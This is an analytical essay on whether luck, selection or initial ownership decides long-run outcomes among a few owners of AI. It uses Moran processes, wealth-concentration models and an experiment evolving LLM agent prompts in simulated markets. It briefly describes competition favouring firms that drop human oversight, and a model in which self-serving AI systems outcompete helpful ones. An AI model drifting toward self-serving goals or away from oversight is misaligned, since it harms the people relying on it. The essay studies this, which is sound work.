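# When luck decides competition among AI owners, does it matter most who holds AI first?

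## The question and the two answers to it

AI systems do a growing share of the work that companies, governments and armies once needed people for. If that continues, whoever directs those systems will direct most of what gets done in the world. There are two views about what would then shape the long run. One is that the values of the first holders would matter most, because nothing that comes later would reliably displace them. The other is that competition among the holders would matter most, because it would change or remove any holders with values that put them at a competitive disadvantage. The first view favours work on who holds AI, while the second favours work on the conditions under which the holders compete.

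Suppose five owners hold nearly all the world's AI in equal shares, and their systems do exactly what they are told. One owner has values the reader likes. The other four care, respectively, about a nation's glory, a founder's family, a creed and a dividend. A reformer has enough money and attention for one campaign. The reformer could try to replace one of those four with another owner whose values the reader likes, or could leave all five in place and work on the terms of their competition, for example through a treaty against an arms race or a tax on the largest holdings.

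Ownership of the hardware already looks a little like this. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But owning chips is different from deciding what runs on them. According to Epoch AI's dataset *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic do not own most of the chips they use, and Anthropic has relied mainly on Amazon and Google for them.

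### Terms

Here, an *owner* is a person, company or state whose instructions AI systems follow (much of the literature says "principal"). A developer that rents its chips can therefore be an owner. *AI capacity* is the computing power, models and machines an owner uses to get things done. The *initial allocation* is the division of AI capacity among owners, and so among their values, when AI first does most of the important work.

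After that, several things can happen to the likeable owner. Suppose it refuses to build autonomous weapons. If better-armed rivals take its data centres as a result, the loss is *selection*, a change in shares that happens because some values help their holders grow or survive better. If an earthquake destroys the data centres instead, the loss is *drift*, a change in shares caused by luck rather than anyone's values. The owner might also keep its whole share but build the weapons, despite hating them, because the other four owners have them. This is *incentive pressure*, where competition changes what an owner does without replacing any owner. Or the founder might die and be succeeded by an heir who sees nothing wrong with the weapons, which is *value change*.

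Selection and drift are terms from biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates the difference with an urn of coloured balls. Selection is like picking balls by colour, while drift is like drawing them blindfolded, so that a small handful often fails to match the mix in the urn. Over many generations of blind draws, a colour can disappear or take over completely without having any defect or advantage. Biologists call the takeover *fixation*, which here means the point at which owners with one set of values hold everything. Small populations drift more than large ones, so luck matters far more in a world of five owners than in a world of five million.

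Selection and incentive pressure are easy to confuse from the outside. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. The travellers on the other roads run out of petrol, so all the traffic is soon on that one road, although nobody chose it wisely or changed course. If the travellers had instead owned a map and changed course, an observer would see traffic on the same road and might explain it the same way. The difference matters to a reformer because selection removes the owner with good values, while incentive pressure leaves the owner in place but takes away the effect of those values.

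### Why the first holders might matter most

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an early statement of the first view in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014). He starts from a model that he calls naive and empirically untenable, in which this year's resources produce next year's, and whoever controls this year's resources controls what they produce. The holders of resources in the model are values rather than people. Christiano treats people and organisations as "soups of potentially conflicting values", and a value controls a resource when somebody is using the resource to serve it.

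Some owners care mostly about the future and reinvest everything. If all owners did this, their holdings would grow at the same rate and their shares of the total would stay the same. Impatient owners spend part of what they hold, so their share shrinks until patient owners have nearly everything. After that, shares stay constant as long as the owners stay patient, so a windfall of 1% of the world's resources may remain 1% for a very long time.

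The model therefore has one kind of selection, which favors patience. If patient holdings grow at 5% a year and all others at 3%, patient holders who begin with 1% of the total will own half of it after about 240 years. But the model is *neutral* between equally patient values, meaning that the difference between them doesn't affect how fast their holders' wealth grows or how long the holders last. For example, a saint and a tyrant who are equally patient would keep the same holdings relative to each other.

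Christiano thinks the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had only a small, or at least unpredictable, effect on today's world. He argues that this is because people have always been the most important resource, and nobody controls the next generation. Children do not reliably inherit their parents' values. Most income goes to wages, so somebody with 1% of the world's capital collects only about 0.3% of world output. States tax or confiscate large fortunes, and the rich die and leave their wealth to managers who never fully share their aims.

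He then argues that AI could reverse all four. The wage reversal is close to arithmetic, because if machines do the work, an owner of 1% of the machines collects 1% of what used to be labour income. Two more reversals concern inheritance. Owners could set the values of new AI systems directly, and could appoint a machine manager that shares their aims exactly and never dies. Both require obedient AI, which the five-owner case assumes. The political reversal is weak because it relies on Christiano's supposition that machines may win political representation. A value held by 1% of the machines would then have 1% of the political weight, and its holders would have no special reason to fear redistribution. If machines obey but cannot vote, the power to tax stays where it was.

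A more recent essay, Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, reaches much the same conclusion through the economics of capital and labour. Capital has historically earned between 20% and 40% of income in the developed world, because extra equipment is of little use without more workers to operate it. Trammell argues that once machines can do the workers' job too, capital's share will rise towards 100%. Nearly everything will then belong to those who were wealthiest at the transition, or their heirs, and within that group to those who save most and invest for the long run. This conclusion depends on no government redistributing on a large scale. A steeply progressive global tax on capital would stop the process, so the reformer's second option remains available even if starting wealth would otherwise decide nearly everything.

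Christiano argues that accidents that destroy resources only lower the growth rate, so 2% growth with 1% of everything lost each year is really 1% growth. If instead one holder's loss is a stranger's windfall, then the chance of receiving such windfalls is itself an asset, and a holder with x% of the world's resources can own x% of it. This argument works for an owner with thousands of separate holdings, whose gains and losses average out. It works much less well for five equal owners who each depend on a few large bets, such as a chip design or the outcome of a war. Each would still keep a fifth on average, but could end up with nothing or everything. Christiano rated the whole argument plausible but "very far from certain".

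### Why competition might matter more

The opposing view is that who holds AI first matters little once rivals compete. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean a world that competition has pushed into a state almost no one would have chosen. The main example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than foragers, but farming drew more food from each piece of land, and the larger populations it supported tended to win the fights over territory. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. It hardly mattered who had held the land first or what they had wanted from it. AI might repeat this pattern among companies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that companies that keep strict human oversight could lose out to those that hand decisions to machines. On this view, adding a second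 likeable owner would help no more than adding a second band of foragers would have. Reformers should instead work on the competition, since it will determine which goals any owner can pursue without losing to rivals. Assadi does concede to the other side that AI systems with stable goals might let a civilisation protect its values from change.

### Three meanings of "decisive"

Part of the disagreement is about what "decisive" means. People who call the initial allocation decisive may mean that it has the largest effect on the expected outcome, that it fixes the actual outcome, or that influencing it is the best use of limited effort. One of these claims can be true while another is false, even in a very simple case.

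Suppose one of the five owners will eventually end up with everything, and luck alone decides which, with equal chances for each. The future scores 100 if a likeable owner prevails and 40 otherwise. Having two likeable owners instead of one raises the expected score from 52 to 64, a large gain. But the initial allocation does not determine who prevails, since even with two likeable owners, one of the others prevails three times in five.

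Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a similar distinction. Its three tests for an event are whether it could easily have gone otherwise, whether its effects will last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future, and whether they predictably change how good we should expect that future to be. An event can pass all three without causing *lock-in*, a large and lasting fall in uncertainty about which values will guide the future. One of the essay's examples is whether the United States or China comes to dominate after superintelligent AI arrives. Either regime might later change beyond recognition, but which one dominates could still affect how good we should expect the future to be. In the five-owner lottery, most of the fall in uncertainty comes later, as luck reduces the number of owners.

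Where effort should go also depends on the chance of success. If the campaign for a second likeable owner has one chance in a hundred of working, its expected gain is 0.12 points. A treaty that reduces wasteful rivalry among the five owners might add only 5 points, whoever prevails, but if it has one chance in twenty of working, its expected gain is 0.25 points. These numbers are invented, and others would reverse the ranking. But they show how the initial allocation could have the largest effect of anything and still be the wrong thing to work on, because it is hard to change.

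### The premises

The argument for concentrating on the first holders needs four things to be true.

1. Luck outweighs selection. Differences in values must do less to the owners' shares than accidents do. *Defence dominance*, a state of technology in which holding resources is much cheaper than seizing them, would help, because it removes conquest as a way for ruthless values to spread. Forethought expects the initial allocation to matter disproportionately in such a world. Track records are poor evidence on this premise. Alchian borrows an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel: pair off two million Parisians to toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day, each pair stopping when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company that has lasted a century may have been good at something, or it may be one of those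 pairs.

2. Luck preserves initial shares. It can do so only on average, and only if it does not lean. Trammell expects rich investors to go on earning better returns than poor ones, which would tilt the odds towards whoever starts out biggest. Accidents that mostly hit the largest owner would tilt them the other way.

3. Owners keep their values. A share that lasts for centuries is no use to the reformer if the owner, or its successor, comes to want something else.

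4. Incentives do not override those values. The owner must be able to act on what it wants while the other four are competing with it.

What happens to the reformer's second owner depends on which of these assumptions is false. If selection is strong, it shrinks unless its values help it grow. If larger owners are disproportionately lucky, a small newcomer's chances are less than proportional to its size. If values change, it survives as an owner the reformer would never have backed. If incentives override values, it keeps its fifth of the world's AI and its good intentions but behaves like the other four owners.

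## What luck alone does to the first holders' shares

Suppose the five owners keep their values, act on them freely, and do neither better nor worse because of them. Then only luck can change their shares. Even if that luck is unbiased, in most models one owner eventually holds nearly everything. How well the initial shares predict which owner that will be depends on how the luck works.

### Fair replacement

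The simplest model comes from genetics. *Fixation probability in Moran-like Processes on graphs* (Keller and Uğurlu, 2024) traces it to a 1958 paper by the statistician Patrick Moran, and biologists call it the Moran process. Applied to AI, the model starts with owners of equal size. Every so often, a randomly chosen owner fails and is replaced by a copy of an owner also chosen at random, possibly the one that failed. For example, a surviving company might buy a bankrupt rival's data centres and spin them off as a separate firm with the buyer's values.

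Suppose i of N owners hold some value A at the start. The number of A-holders rises by one if an owner without A fails and a copy of an A-holder replaces it, which has probability (N − i)/N × i/N. It falls by one if an A-holder fails and a copy of an owner without A replaces it, which has probability i/N × (N − i)/N. These probabilities are equal for any number of A-holders, so the expected number stays at i. The actual number changes at random until it reaches 0 or N, and then stays there because only one kind of owner is left to copy. If p is the probability that it ends at N, the expected final number is p × N. This must equal i, so p = i/N.

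The chance of fixation therefore equals the initial share, which is 20% for one likeable owner among five. In *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, Chakraborty (2026) uses the same result to illustrate Motoo Kimura's neutral theory of molecular evolution, which describes this kind of drift among gene variants.

Keller and Uğurlu prove that the result also holds on a network where owners can replace only their neighbours, as long as each owner is as likely to fill a gap as to leave one. An owner that a government always rescues would break this condition, since it would fill gaps but never leave one, and its chance of taking over would be higher than its share.

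Chakraborty also gives the average time until a value with a single holder either dies out or takes over. It is N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N − 1)) replacements, or 10.4 for five owners. With five owners, a value that dies out does so after about 8 replacements on average, while one that takes over needs about 20.

### Luck and standstill

At one replacement a decade, 10.4 replacements take about a century. But with five owners, that rate means each lasts only about 50 years on average. The owners in this argument could last far longer, because a machine manager need not die. If each lasts 10,000 years on average, replacements come about 2,000 years apart, and drift is too slow to matter for most purposes. There is a 95% chance that all five original owners remain after a century, and the likeable owner's values take about 21,000 years on average to win or lose.

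The likeable owner's expected share stays at 20% forever both in this standstill and under fair replacement, so the two are easy to confuse. In the standstill its actual share also stays at 20%, while under fair replacement the owner eventually holds everything or nothing.

Whether the standstill or the lottery is better depends on what the owner wants to do. If it wants to preserve a large wilderness and a fifth of the world's AI capacity is enough for that, a standstill guarantees success, while the lottery gives only a 20% chance. If it wants to abolish torture everywhere, a fifth of the capacity may never be enough, and the lottery at least offers a 20% chance of success. If the good it does is proportional to its share, the standstill and the lottery have the same expected value.

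### Fair bets between unequal owners

The Moran process treats every owner as one unit, but real owners differ in size. The *yard-sale model*, which physicists and economists use to study inequality, allows for this. Two randomly chosen owners each stake some fraction of what the poorer one has, and a fair coin decides who wins. If such bets go on without end, one owner's share approaches 100%, and each owner's chance of being that owner equals its initial share (Börgers and Greengard, 2023, *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model*).

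A fair bet leaves each owner's expected share unchanged, and shares can settle only when one owner has everything. So an owner that starts with 80% against one rival has an 80% chance of ending up with everything. Staking a smaller fraction of its wealth doesn't change that chance.

A bet at even odds is fair only when both sides risk the same amount. In a war to the finish, the sides usually risk different amounts. If an owner with 20% of the world's capacity fights an owner with 80% and the winner takes all, the war is a fair bet only if the larger side has an 80% chance of winning. Even odds would favor the smaller side, raising its expected share from 20% to 50%.

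### Growth luck

Much of an owner's luck doesn't reduce its rivals' capacity. For example, a new chip design may work better than expected, so the owner's capacity grows faster that year while its rivals' capacity grows as usual. The standard model of this kind of luck goes back to Robert Gibrat, who proposed in 1931 that a firm's percentage growth doesn't depend on its size. Each year, the model multiplies each owner's capacity by a separate random factor, drawn from the same distribution for all owners.

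If the owner with 80% and its single rival with 20% each have a yearly *volatility* of 30%, the yearly change in the logarithm of each owner's capacity has a standard deviation of 0.3. The first owner starts four times as large as the second, and the logarithm of four is 1.39. Each year, luck changes the logarithm of this ratio by an amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or 0.42, because both owners contribute. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore a random walk. After t years its standard deviation is 0.42 × √t, or 1.3 after 10 years, 4.2 after 100 and 13.4 after 1,000. The head start is still worth 1.39, so the typical effect of luck is about as large as the head start after 10 years and three times as large after 100.

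The large owner is safer at first against four rivals with 5% each than against one rival with 20%, because each of the four is further behind. Later it is less safe against the four, because any of them might have a long lucky run.

| Years | Chance that the 80% owner is the largest, against one rival with 20% | Against four rivals with 5% each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 94% |
| 100 | 63% | 47% |
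| 1,000 | 54% | 27% |
| Long-run limit | 50% | 20% |

Under growth luck, each of N owners is equally likely to be the largest in the long run, whatever it started with. The chance that the largest owner holds a given value therefore depends on how many owners hold it. If the four small owners have likeable values and the large one doesn't, the largest owner eventually has an 80% chance of being one with likeable values, whereas fair bets give those values a 20% chance of ending up with everything.

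Growth luck also concentrates capacity. After a century, the larger of the two owners in the first column, whichever it is, typically has about 95% of the total. Fargione, Lehman and Polasky (2011), in *Entrepreneurs, Chance, and the Deterministic Concentration of Wealth*, simulated 100,000 equally talented entrepreneurs who began with equal wealth. In a run consistent with a yearly volatility of 30%, the richest 1% went from holding 40% of all wealth to 90% within a century. The speed of concentration depended on how much returns varied, not on how fast the economy grew.

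However, no owner's victory is final under pure growth luck. A random walk always comes back eventually, so even an owner with 99.99% will one day fall behind, although this may take an immense amount of time. An owner can win for good only if something else eliminates its rival. For example, if an owner folds once its share falls below 1%, the owner that started with 80% survives about 65% of the time. This follows from the same reasoning as in the Moran process, applied to the logarithm of the ratio of the two owners' shares.

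The large owner's expected capacity stays four times its rival's forever, because both grow at the same average rate, but eventually the large owner is ahead only about half the time. Both can be true because a few extremely lucky outcomes account for most of the average. In simulations by Fargione and colleagues, average wealth also grew far larger than the typical entrepreneur's wealth.

So it matters whether the good an owner does depends on its capacity or its share. An early lead keeps its full expected value if every extra unit of capacity does as much good as the last, without limit. But if owners are dividing a fixed amount of land, energy and matter, the good each does depends on its share, and the lead fades.

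Luck would also work differently if the total to divide were fixed, because once growth stops, one owner can gain only what another loses. Suppose the owners' shares depend on luck in growth for a century, and the owners then make fair bets against each other until one owns everything. The owner that started with 80% ends up with everything about 62% of the time, because that is its expected share when the bets begin. If growth luck lasts only ten years, the figure is 74%.

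### How fast the lead fades

The table's 30% volatility is an assumption, and halving it makes everything take four times as long. Fernholz and Fernholz (2014), in *Instability and Concentration in the Distribution of Wealth*, cite a volatility of roughly 15% for the return on owning a house, and higher figures for private businesses. At 15%, the large owner's chance of being ahead of its single rival takes 400 years instead of 100 to fall to 63%.

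Owners can also reduce their volatility. In Fernholz and Fernholz's model, equally patient and equally able households live forever, and wealth still concentrates in one of them. The speed depends only on how much risk the households cannot share or insure. An owner that spreads its capacity evenly over 100 unrelated projects, each with a volatility of 30%, has an overall volatility of about 3%. If both owners do this, the large one's chance takes 10,000 years to fall to 63%. If they also swap stakes until each has the same mix of projects, their shares stop moving. Five owners afraid of losing everything would have good reason to agree to this swap, which would preserve the initial allocation almost exactly.

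Luck might also fade without any deal. Cardoso, Goncalves and Iglesias (2022), in *Equal opportunities lead to maximum wealth inequality*, argue that any market in which all owners have the same expected return must end in maximum inequality. Their proof assumes only that every owner faces some risk in every period, but the conclusion doesn't follow if the risks shrink quickly enough. Suppose volatility starts at 30% and falls by 5% of its value each year. The total luck over all time then equals about ten years' worth at the original rate, and the 80% owner ends up permanently ahead about 85% of the time. AI could follow this pattern if the most important discoveries come early and later ones change little. Luck in the first few decades would then matter a great deal, and the shares would hardly move afterwards.

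### Luck that leans

All these results assume that luck affects large and small owners alike. This assumption is known as Gibrat's law, and the best evidence on it comes from ordinary firms. In *Gibrat's Law*, Santarelli, Klomp and Thurik review about 60 tests and conclude that the law is neither generally valid nor systematically wrong. Among firms that survive, small ones often grow faster than large ones, but small firms are also more likely to fail. One of the reviewed studies, Fariñas and Moreno (2000), found that these two effects roughly cancelled out among 1,971 Spanish manufacturers.

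The law fits the largest firms best, which gives some support for applying it to AI owners. But none of these firms had close to a fifth of the world's productive capacity, and the tests cover years or decades rather than centuries. A departure from the law too small for these tests to detect could still determine the long-run outcome.

Suppose size is an advantage, as Trammell expects it to be among investors, and whichever of the two owners is larger grows five percentage points a year faster. One of them then pulls away permanently, and about 77% of the time it is the one that started with 80%. If the advantage is only one point, one owner still eventually pulls away, but the chance that it is the original leader falls to 57%.

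If the lean favours the smaller owner, neither owner wins. *A Statistical Model of Inequality* (Fernholz, 2016) shows that when something keeps pulling fortunes back towards the average, the distribution of wealth can settle into a stable shape that depends only on the strength of the pull and the size of the shocks. Suppose the pull closes 5% of the gap between our two owners each year, measured on the logarithmic scale. After a century the original leader is no more likely to be ahead than its rival, and the larger owner typically has only about 71% of the total. The initial allocation therefore has almost no long-run effect, even though selection plays no part. Progressive taxes, antitrust action or technology leaking from leaders to followers could create such a pull.

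### What the reformer should buy

Under fair replacement and fair bets, the initial allocation has the largest effect on the expected outcome. Each percentage point of initial share adds one percentage point to an owner's chance of fixation, and nothing else in these models changes the odds. The initial allocation doesn't determine the actual outcome, since an owner that starts with 80% still loses one time in five.

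The initial allocation can fix the actual outcome only if shares stay constant, or nearly so. That might happen if owners live very long, if they pool their risks, or if luck stops affecting shares early. If the reformer expects any of these, what fair luck would do over millions of years matters less, and who is ahead when the shares stop moving matters more.

The kind of luck also affects what a reformer should aim for. Suppose they can either double the likeable owner's capacity or found a second likeable owner with 1% of the world's total. Under fair bets, doubling is far better, because the new owner adds only about one percentage point to the chance of success. Under growth luck, doubling makes no difference in the long run, while the new owner eventually raises the chance that a likeable owner is the largest from one in five to two in six. At 30% volatility this would take many centuries,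 and a 1% owner may fail long before then.

Under growth luck, an owner can also raise its long-run chance by splitting itself up, but only while some other owners refuse to split. If the likeable owner alone split into two independent halves with the same values, its chance would rise from one in five to two in six without any new capacity. If all five owners split into pieces of equal size, the number of pieces that hold a value would be proportional to the capacity behind it, and the value's chance of coming out on top would again equal its initial share. Some owners might refuse to split, perhaps because a founder cannot bear to give up control. They would then lose ground because of their values, which makes this a case of selection rather than luck.

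## When selection outweighs luck

The likeable owner's values may put it at a disadvantage, for example because it refuses to build weapons that its rivals profit from. Luck still affects every owner, but the odds are no longer fair. Whether the initial allocation still matters most depends on how large the disadvantage is, how many owners there are and how long they compete.

### A disadvantage in the Moran process

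The Moran process needs only one change to include selection. Every owner is still equally likely to fail, but when one does, each likeable owner is r times as likely to be copied as each of the others. Values are neutral when r is 1, and likeable values have a 5% disadvantage when r is 0.95.

Chakraborty shows that the number of likeable owners is 1/r times as likely to fall by one as to rise by one, whether they are rare or common. The當前 chance of fixation must equal its average after the next replacement, because it already accounts for every way that replacement could go. Each additional likeable owner must therefore add 1/r times as much to the chance as the one before it. If r is below 1, for example, gains are rarer than losses, so a gain has to add more to the chance than a loss takes away.

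Take five owners and r = 0.5. If the first likeable owner adds 1 unit to the chance of fixation, the second adds 2, the third 4, the fourth 8 and the fifth 16. Five likeable owners out of five make fixation certain, so 31 units are worth 100%, and a single likeable owner has a chance of 1/31, or about 3%. The same sum for any r, i and N gives the general formula:

chance of fixation = (1 − r^−i)/(1 − r^−N)

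The formula also covers values that make an owner more fragile. A likeable owner has exactly the same chance if others copy it as often as they copy any other owner and it is 1/r times as likely to fail.

### Two campaigns with five owners

With five owners and a 5% disadvantage for likeable ones, a single likeable owner's values have about an 18% chance of fixation, compared with 20% if they were neutral. Further likeable owners add about 19, 20, 21 and 22 percentage points in turn. A reformer who adds a second likeable owner, with the same disadvantage, therefore raises the chance to 37%. Removing the disadvantage instead, perhaps through a treaty that bans the weapons for everyone, raises it only to 20%.

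At a 50% disadvantage the ranking reverses. One likeable owner has a 3% chance. Adding a second raises it to 10%, but removing the disadvantage raises it to 20%. Even four likeable owners out of five have a 48% chance. The two campaigns do equally well when the disadvantage is about 32%.

For a small advantage or disadvantage, a simpler formula shows where these numbers come from. Let p be the initial share of likeable owners and let s be r − 1, so that a 5% disadvantage is s = −0.05. The chance of fixation is then about

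p + (N s/2) p(1 − p)

The first term is the effect of the initial allocation, which is the same as under luck alone. The second is the effect of selection, which grows with the number of owners. When there are five owners and a fifth of them are likeable, removing a disadvantage of one percentage point adds about 0.4 points to the chance. With 1,000 owners and the same share likeable, removing a disadvantage of only a tenth of a point adds about 8 points.

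The approximation fails when selection is strong. At a 50% disadvantage with five owners, it puts the likeable owner's chance at zero, but the true chance is 3%.

The four other owners may also grow at different rates. Braga, Wardil and Martinez-Garcia (2026), in *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection*, extended the approximation to any number of competing types and checked it against simulations. They found that a type's chance of taking over is higher than its initial share if its fitness is above the initial average, and lower if its fitness is below it. So the reformer should care which owner the newcomer replaces. Suppose the owner devoted to dividends has a 5% advantage, the likeable owner has a 5% disadvantage, and the other three are in between. Replacing the dividend owner with a second likeable owner gives likeable values a 37% chance of taking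 over, while replacing one of the middle three gives them 36%. The difference is small because there are only five owners and the advantages are modest.

### How few owners is few enough

The next table keeps the disadvantage at 5% and varies the number of owners. The last column shows what happens if the reformer removes the disadvantage but does not change the allocation.

| Owners | One fifth likeable | Two fifths likeable | One fifth likeable, disadvantage removed |
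|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 37% | 20% |
| 20 | 13% | 28% | 20% |
| 50 | 6% | 15% | 20% |
| 100 | 1% | 4% | 20% |
| 1,000 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | 20% |

Doubling the likeable share works better than removing the disadvantage when there are up to about 37 owners, and the reverse is true when there are more. With 1,000 owners, 200 of them likeable, the chance of fixation is about one in 700 quadrillion. Doubling the likeable owners to 400 makes fixation tens of thousands of times more likely, but the chance is still effectively zero.

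The more owners there are, the longer luck takes to settle the contest. With one likeable owner among five, and values that give neither side an advantage, one side wins after about 10 replacements on average, or two per owner. A 5% bias has little effect over so few replacements. With 200 likeable owners among 1,000, settling the contest would take about 500,000 replacements by luck alone, or 500 per owner. Over that many replacements, even a small bias decides the outcome long before luck could.

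The usual rule of thumb is to multiply the number of owners, N, by the size of the advantage or disadvantage, s. Luck dominates when Ns is well below 1, and selection dominates when it is well above 1. According to *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008), fixation probabilities stay close to their neutral values when Ns is very small, and a rare strategy with a disadvantage has no significant chance of taking over when Ns is very large. The latter result matches the equations for an infinite population, which leave out luck.

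With five owners, N times s (the number of owners times the disadvantage) reaches 1 at a 20% disadvantage, which cuts the likeable owner's chance from 20% to 12%. With 1,000 owners, a disadvantage of 0.1% cuts that owner's chance by about the same proportion. So having few owners protects likeable values against small disadvantages but not against large ones. Anyone arguing that luck will decide among five owners has to show that the owners' values change their prospects by much less than 20%. With 1,000 owners, they would have to rule out differences far too small for anyone to measure.

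The rule needs care when the likeable values are an advantage but start out rare. If one owner among 1,000 has a 5% advantage, its values still die out 95% of the time, because a run of bad luck can easily eliminate a single owner. This happens even though N times s is 50, which is large enough to suggest that selection decides everything. A second such owner nearly doubles the chance of fixation, from 4.8% to 9.3%. With 60 of them the chance is 95%, and more owners add little. For values that help their holders grow, the reformer may therefore contribute most by getting enough owners to hold them that bad luck is unlikely to wipe them out.

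### Counting owners correctly

Counting owners can overstate N. If 1,000 owners belong to five blocs, and each bloc fails as a whole and is replaced by a copy of another, luck is as strong as it would be among five owners. Biologists handle such cases with an *effective population size*, which is often much smaller than the number of individuals.

Harsh competition can also lower the effective number. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (2025) models a population in which selection acts on performance that is partly inherited and partly noise. Stronger selection speeds up adaptation to a point, but beyond it slows adaptation down, because the winners are increasingly those who had the most luck. If only the top one or two AI owners survive a race, the outcome could therefore depend more on luck than the number of entrants suggests.

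Evidence from living species gives the rule qualified support. If it holds, mildly harmful mutations should be more common in species with small effective populations, where selection is too weak to remove them. *A Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes* found no significant relationship across all its species together. It did find the expected pattern after accounting for whether a species reproduces sexually. Population size seems to matter, but other differences between species can hide its effect. The same could easily be true of AI owners, who differ in many ways besides their number.

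### When time is short

The chance of fixation describes the end of the contest, which may never come. Defence dominance or a binding settlement could stop owners from gaining on each other after a few decades. The relevant measure would then be how far selection had moved the shares by that time.

Without luck, if every likeable owner's capacity grows each round by r times the factor by which its rivals' capacity grows, the odds of likeable to other capacity are multiplied by r. The logarithm of the odds therefore changes by ln r each round. With a 5% disadvantage (r = 0.95), a likeable share of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, falls to 13% after 10 rounds and to 2% after 50. Patient holders gain on impatient ones in the same way in Christiano's model.

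The initial allocation sets the starting odds, and the strength of selection determines how quickly they change. If the reformer doubles the likeable share from 20% to 40%, the odds rise from 1:4 to 2:3. A 5% disadvantage takes 19 rounds to undo that gain. Until then, doubling the share does more for likeable values than removing the disadvantage would, and afterwards it does less. A 50% disadvantage undoes the gain before the end of the second round. Changing the initial allocation is therefore more worthwhile when the contest is short, as it is when there are few owners, but a large disadvantage can outweigh either condition.

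With AI, a round of competition could be very short. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models competition among AI systems that can pass through many generations within one human generation. In one example, helping humans reduces a system's reproduction by 5% in each AI generation and brings no special reward. After 50 AI generations, the ratio of helpful to purely self-serving systems has fallen to about 8% of its starting value. The model covers competition among AI systems, not owners, so it doesn't show that owners would face 50 rounds in so short a time. But if AI lets owners reinvest and expand much faster than companies do today, 19 rounds might take a few years instead of a few decades.

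Lo and Zhao also prove that the initial shares have no effect on which type selection favours in their model, as long as that type is present at the start. Selection cannot create a type that is absent, so over a very long contest the initial allocation matters only through which types it includes. A reformer who merely reduces the share of the most ruthless values delays the outcome. Excluding those values entirely changes which values can win, but only for as long as no existing owner adopts them.

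### Disadvantages that build up every year

In the Moran process, a disadvantage matters only when one owner fails and another fills the gap. But many disadvantages would recur every year. An owner that spends 5% of its annual capacity on a cause it cares about, while its rivals reinvest everything, falls a little further behind each year even if no owner fails.

A steady disadvantage in growth eventually outweighs luck, because its effect grows in proportion to time, while the typical effect of luck grows with the square root of time. Suppose the likeable owner's yearly growth factor is 5% lower than its rival's, and luck gives each owner's growth a yearly volatility of 30%. After 10 years, the disadvantage has lowered the logarithm of the ratio between their capacities by 0.5, while the typical effect of luck is 1.3. The two effects are about equal after 68 years. After 1,000 years, the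 disadvantage has lowered the logarithm by 51, and the typical effect of luck is 13. A 1% disadvantage would take about 1,800 years to equal the typical effect of luck.

Having few owners gives much less protection under growth luck than in the Moran process. Suppose two owners start with equal shares and either one folds if its share falls below 1%. With neutral values, each has a 50% chance of surviving. A yearly disadvantage of 5% cuts the likeable owner's chance to less than 10%. In the Moran process with two owners, a 5% disadvantage cuts it only to 49%, because the first replacement that changes anything ends the contest. Under growth luck, the contest can last for decades, and the disadvantage applies every year.

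So N times s is the right test only if the disadvantage acts when owners are replaced. A yearly disadvantage should instead be compared with the volatility of growth. This weakens the argument that long-lived owners would preserve the initial allocation. Long lives slow drift through replacement, but they also give a yearly disadvantage more time to build up.

Insurance has a similar drawback. If owners spread their capacity over enough unrelated projects to cut their volatility to 3%, a 5% disadvantage outweighs luck in less than a year. Spreading risks preserves the initial allocation only if the owners' values are neutral or nearly neutral.

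### Selection and luck in an experiment

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) simulated both selection and luck in small populations of AI agents. The background was a dispute over whether AI systems will evolve in dangerous ways. Viktor Müller and colleagues warned that they could, and Maarten Boudry replied that AI is still more like a domesticated species than a wild one.

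Each population had 20 agents, all running the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before its task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. They never learned the rules of their market, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not adapt to what they were paid for.

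The researchers ran two markets. In one, they fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. In the other, they didn't penalize mistakes but charged one unit for every token, or piece of text, that an agent produced. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it by picking one of the five most profitable survivors at random and having the language model write a variation of that survivor's prompt.

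A third condition, with no payments or bankruptcies, served as a neutral control. In every round, two randomly chosen agents left, and each replacement received a varied copy of a randomly chosen prompt. This is close to the Moran process with neutral values, except that the copies were imperfect. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

| | Market with fines for mistakes | Market with charges for text | Neutral control |
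|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first round to last | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Average tokens per answer | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Final agents from the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |

Accuracy also rose in the control, although with ten runs the rise was not statistically significant. If the rise was real, it was probably because rewriting tends to make prompts more elaborate, and agents that show more working make fewer mistakes. That would be closer to value change, with copies differing from their originals in a consistent direction, than to selection or drift. Some of the rise to 94% in the market with fines may have had the same cause, so the better measure of selection is the gap between 94% and the control's 67%. In the market that charged for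 text, selection pushed accuracy down to 10% even though rewriting, if anything, pushed it up.

The repeated runs also help separate selection from luck. Every run of the market with fines ended with higher accuracy than every run of the market that charged for text, whereas drift would have sent runs of the same market in different directions.

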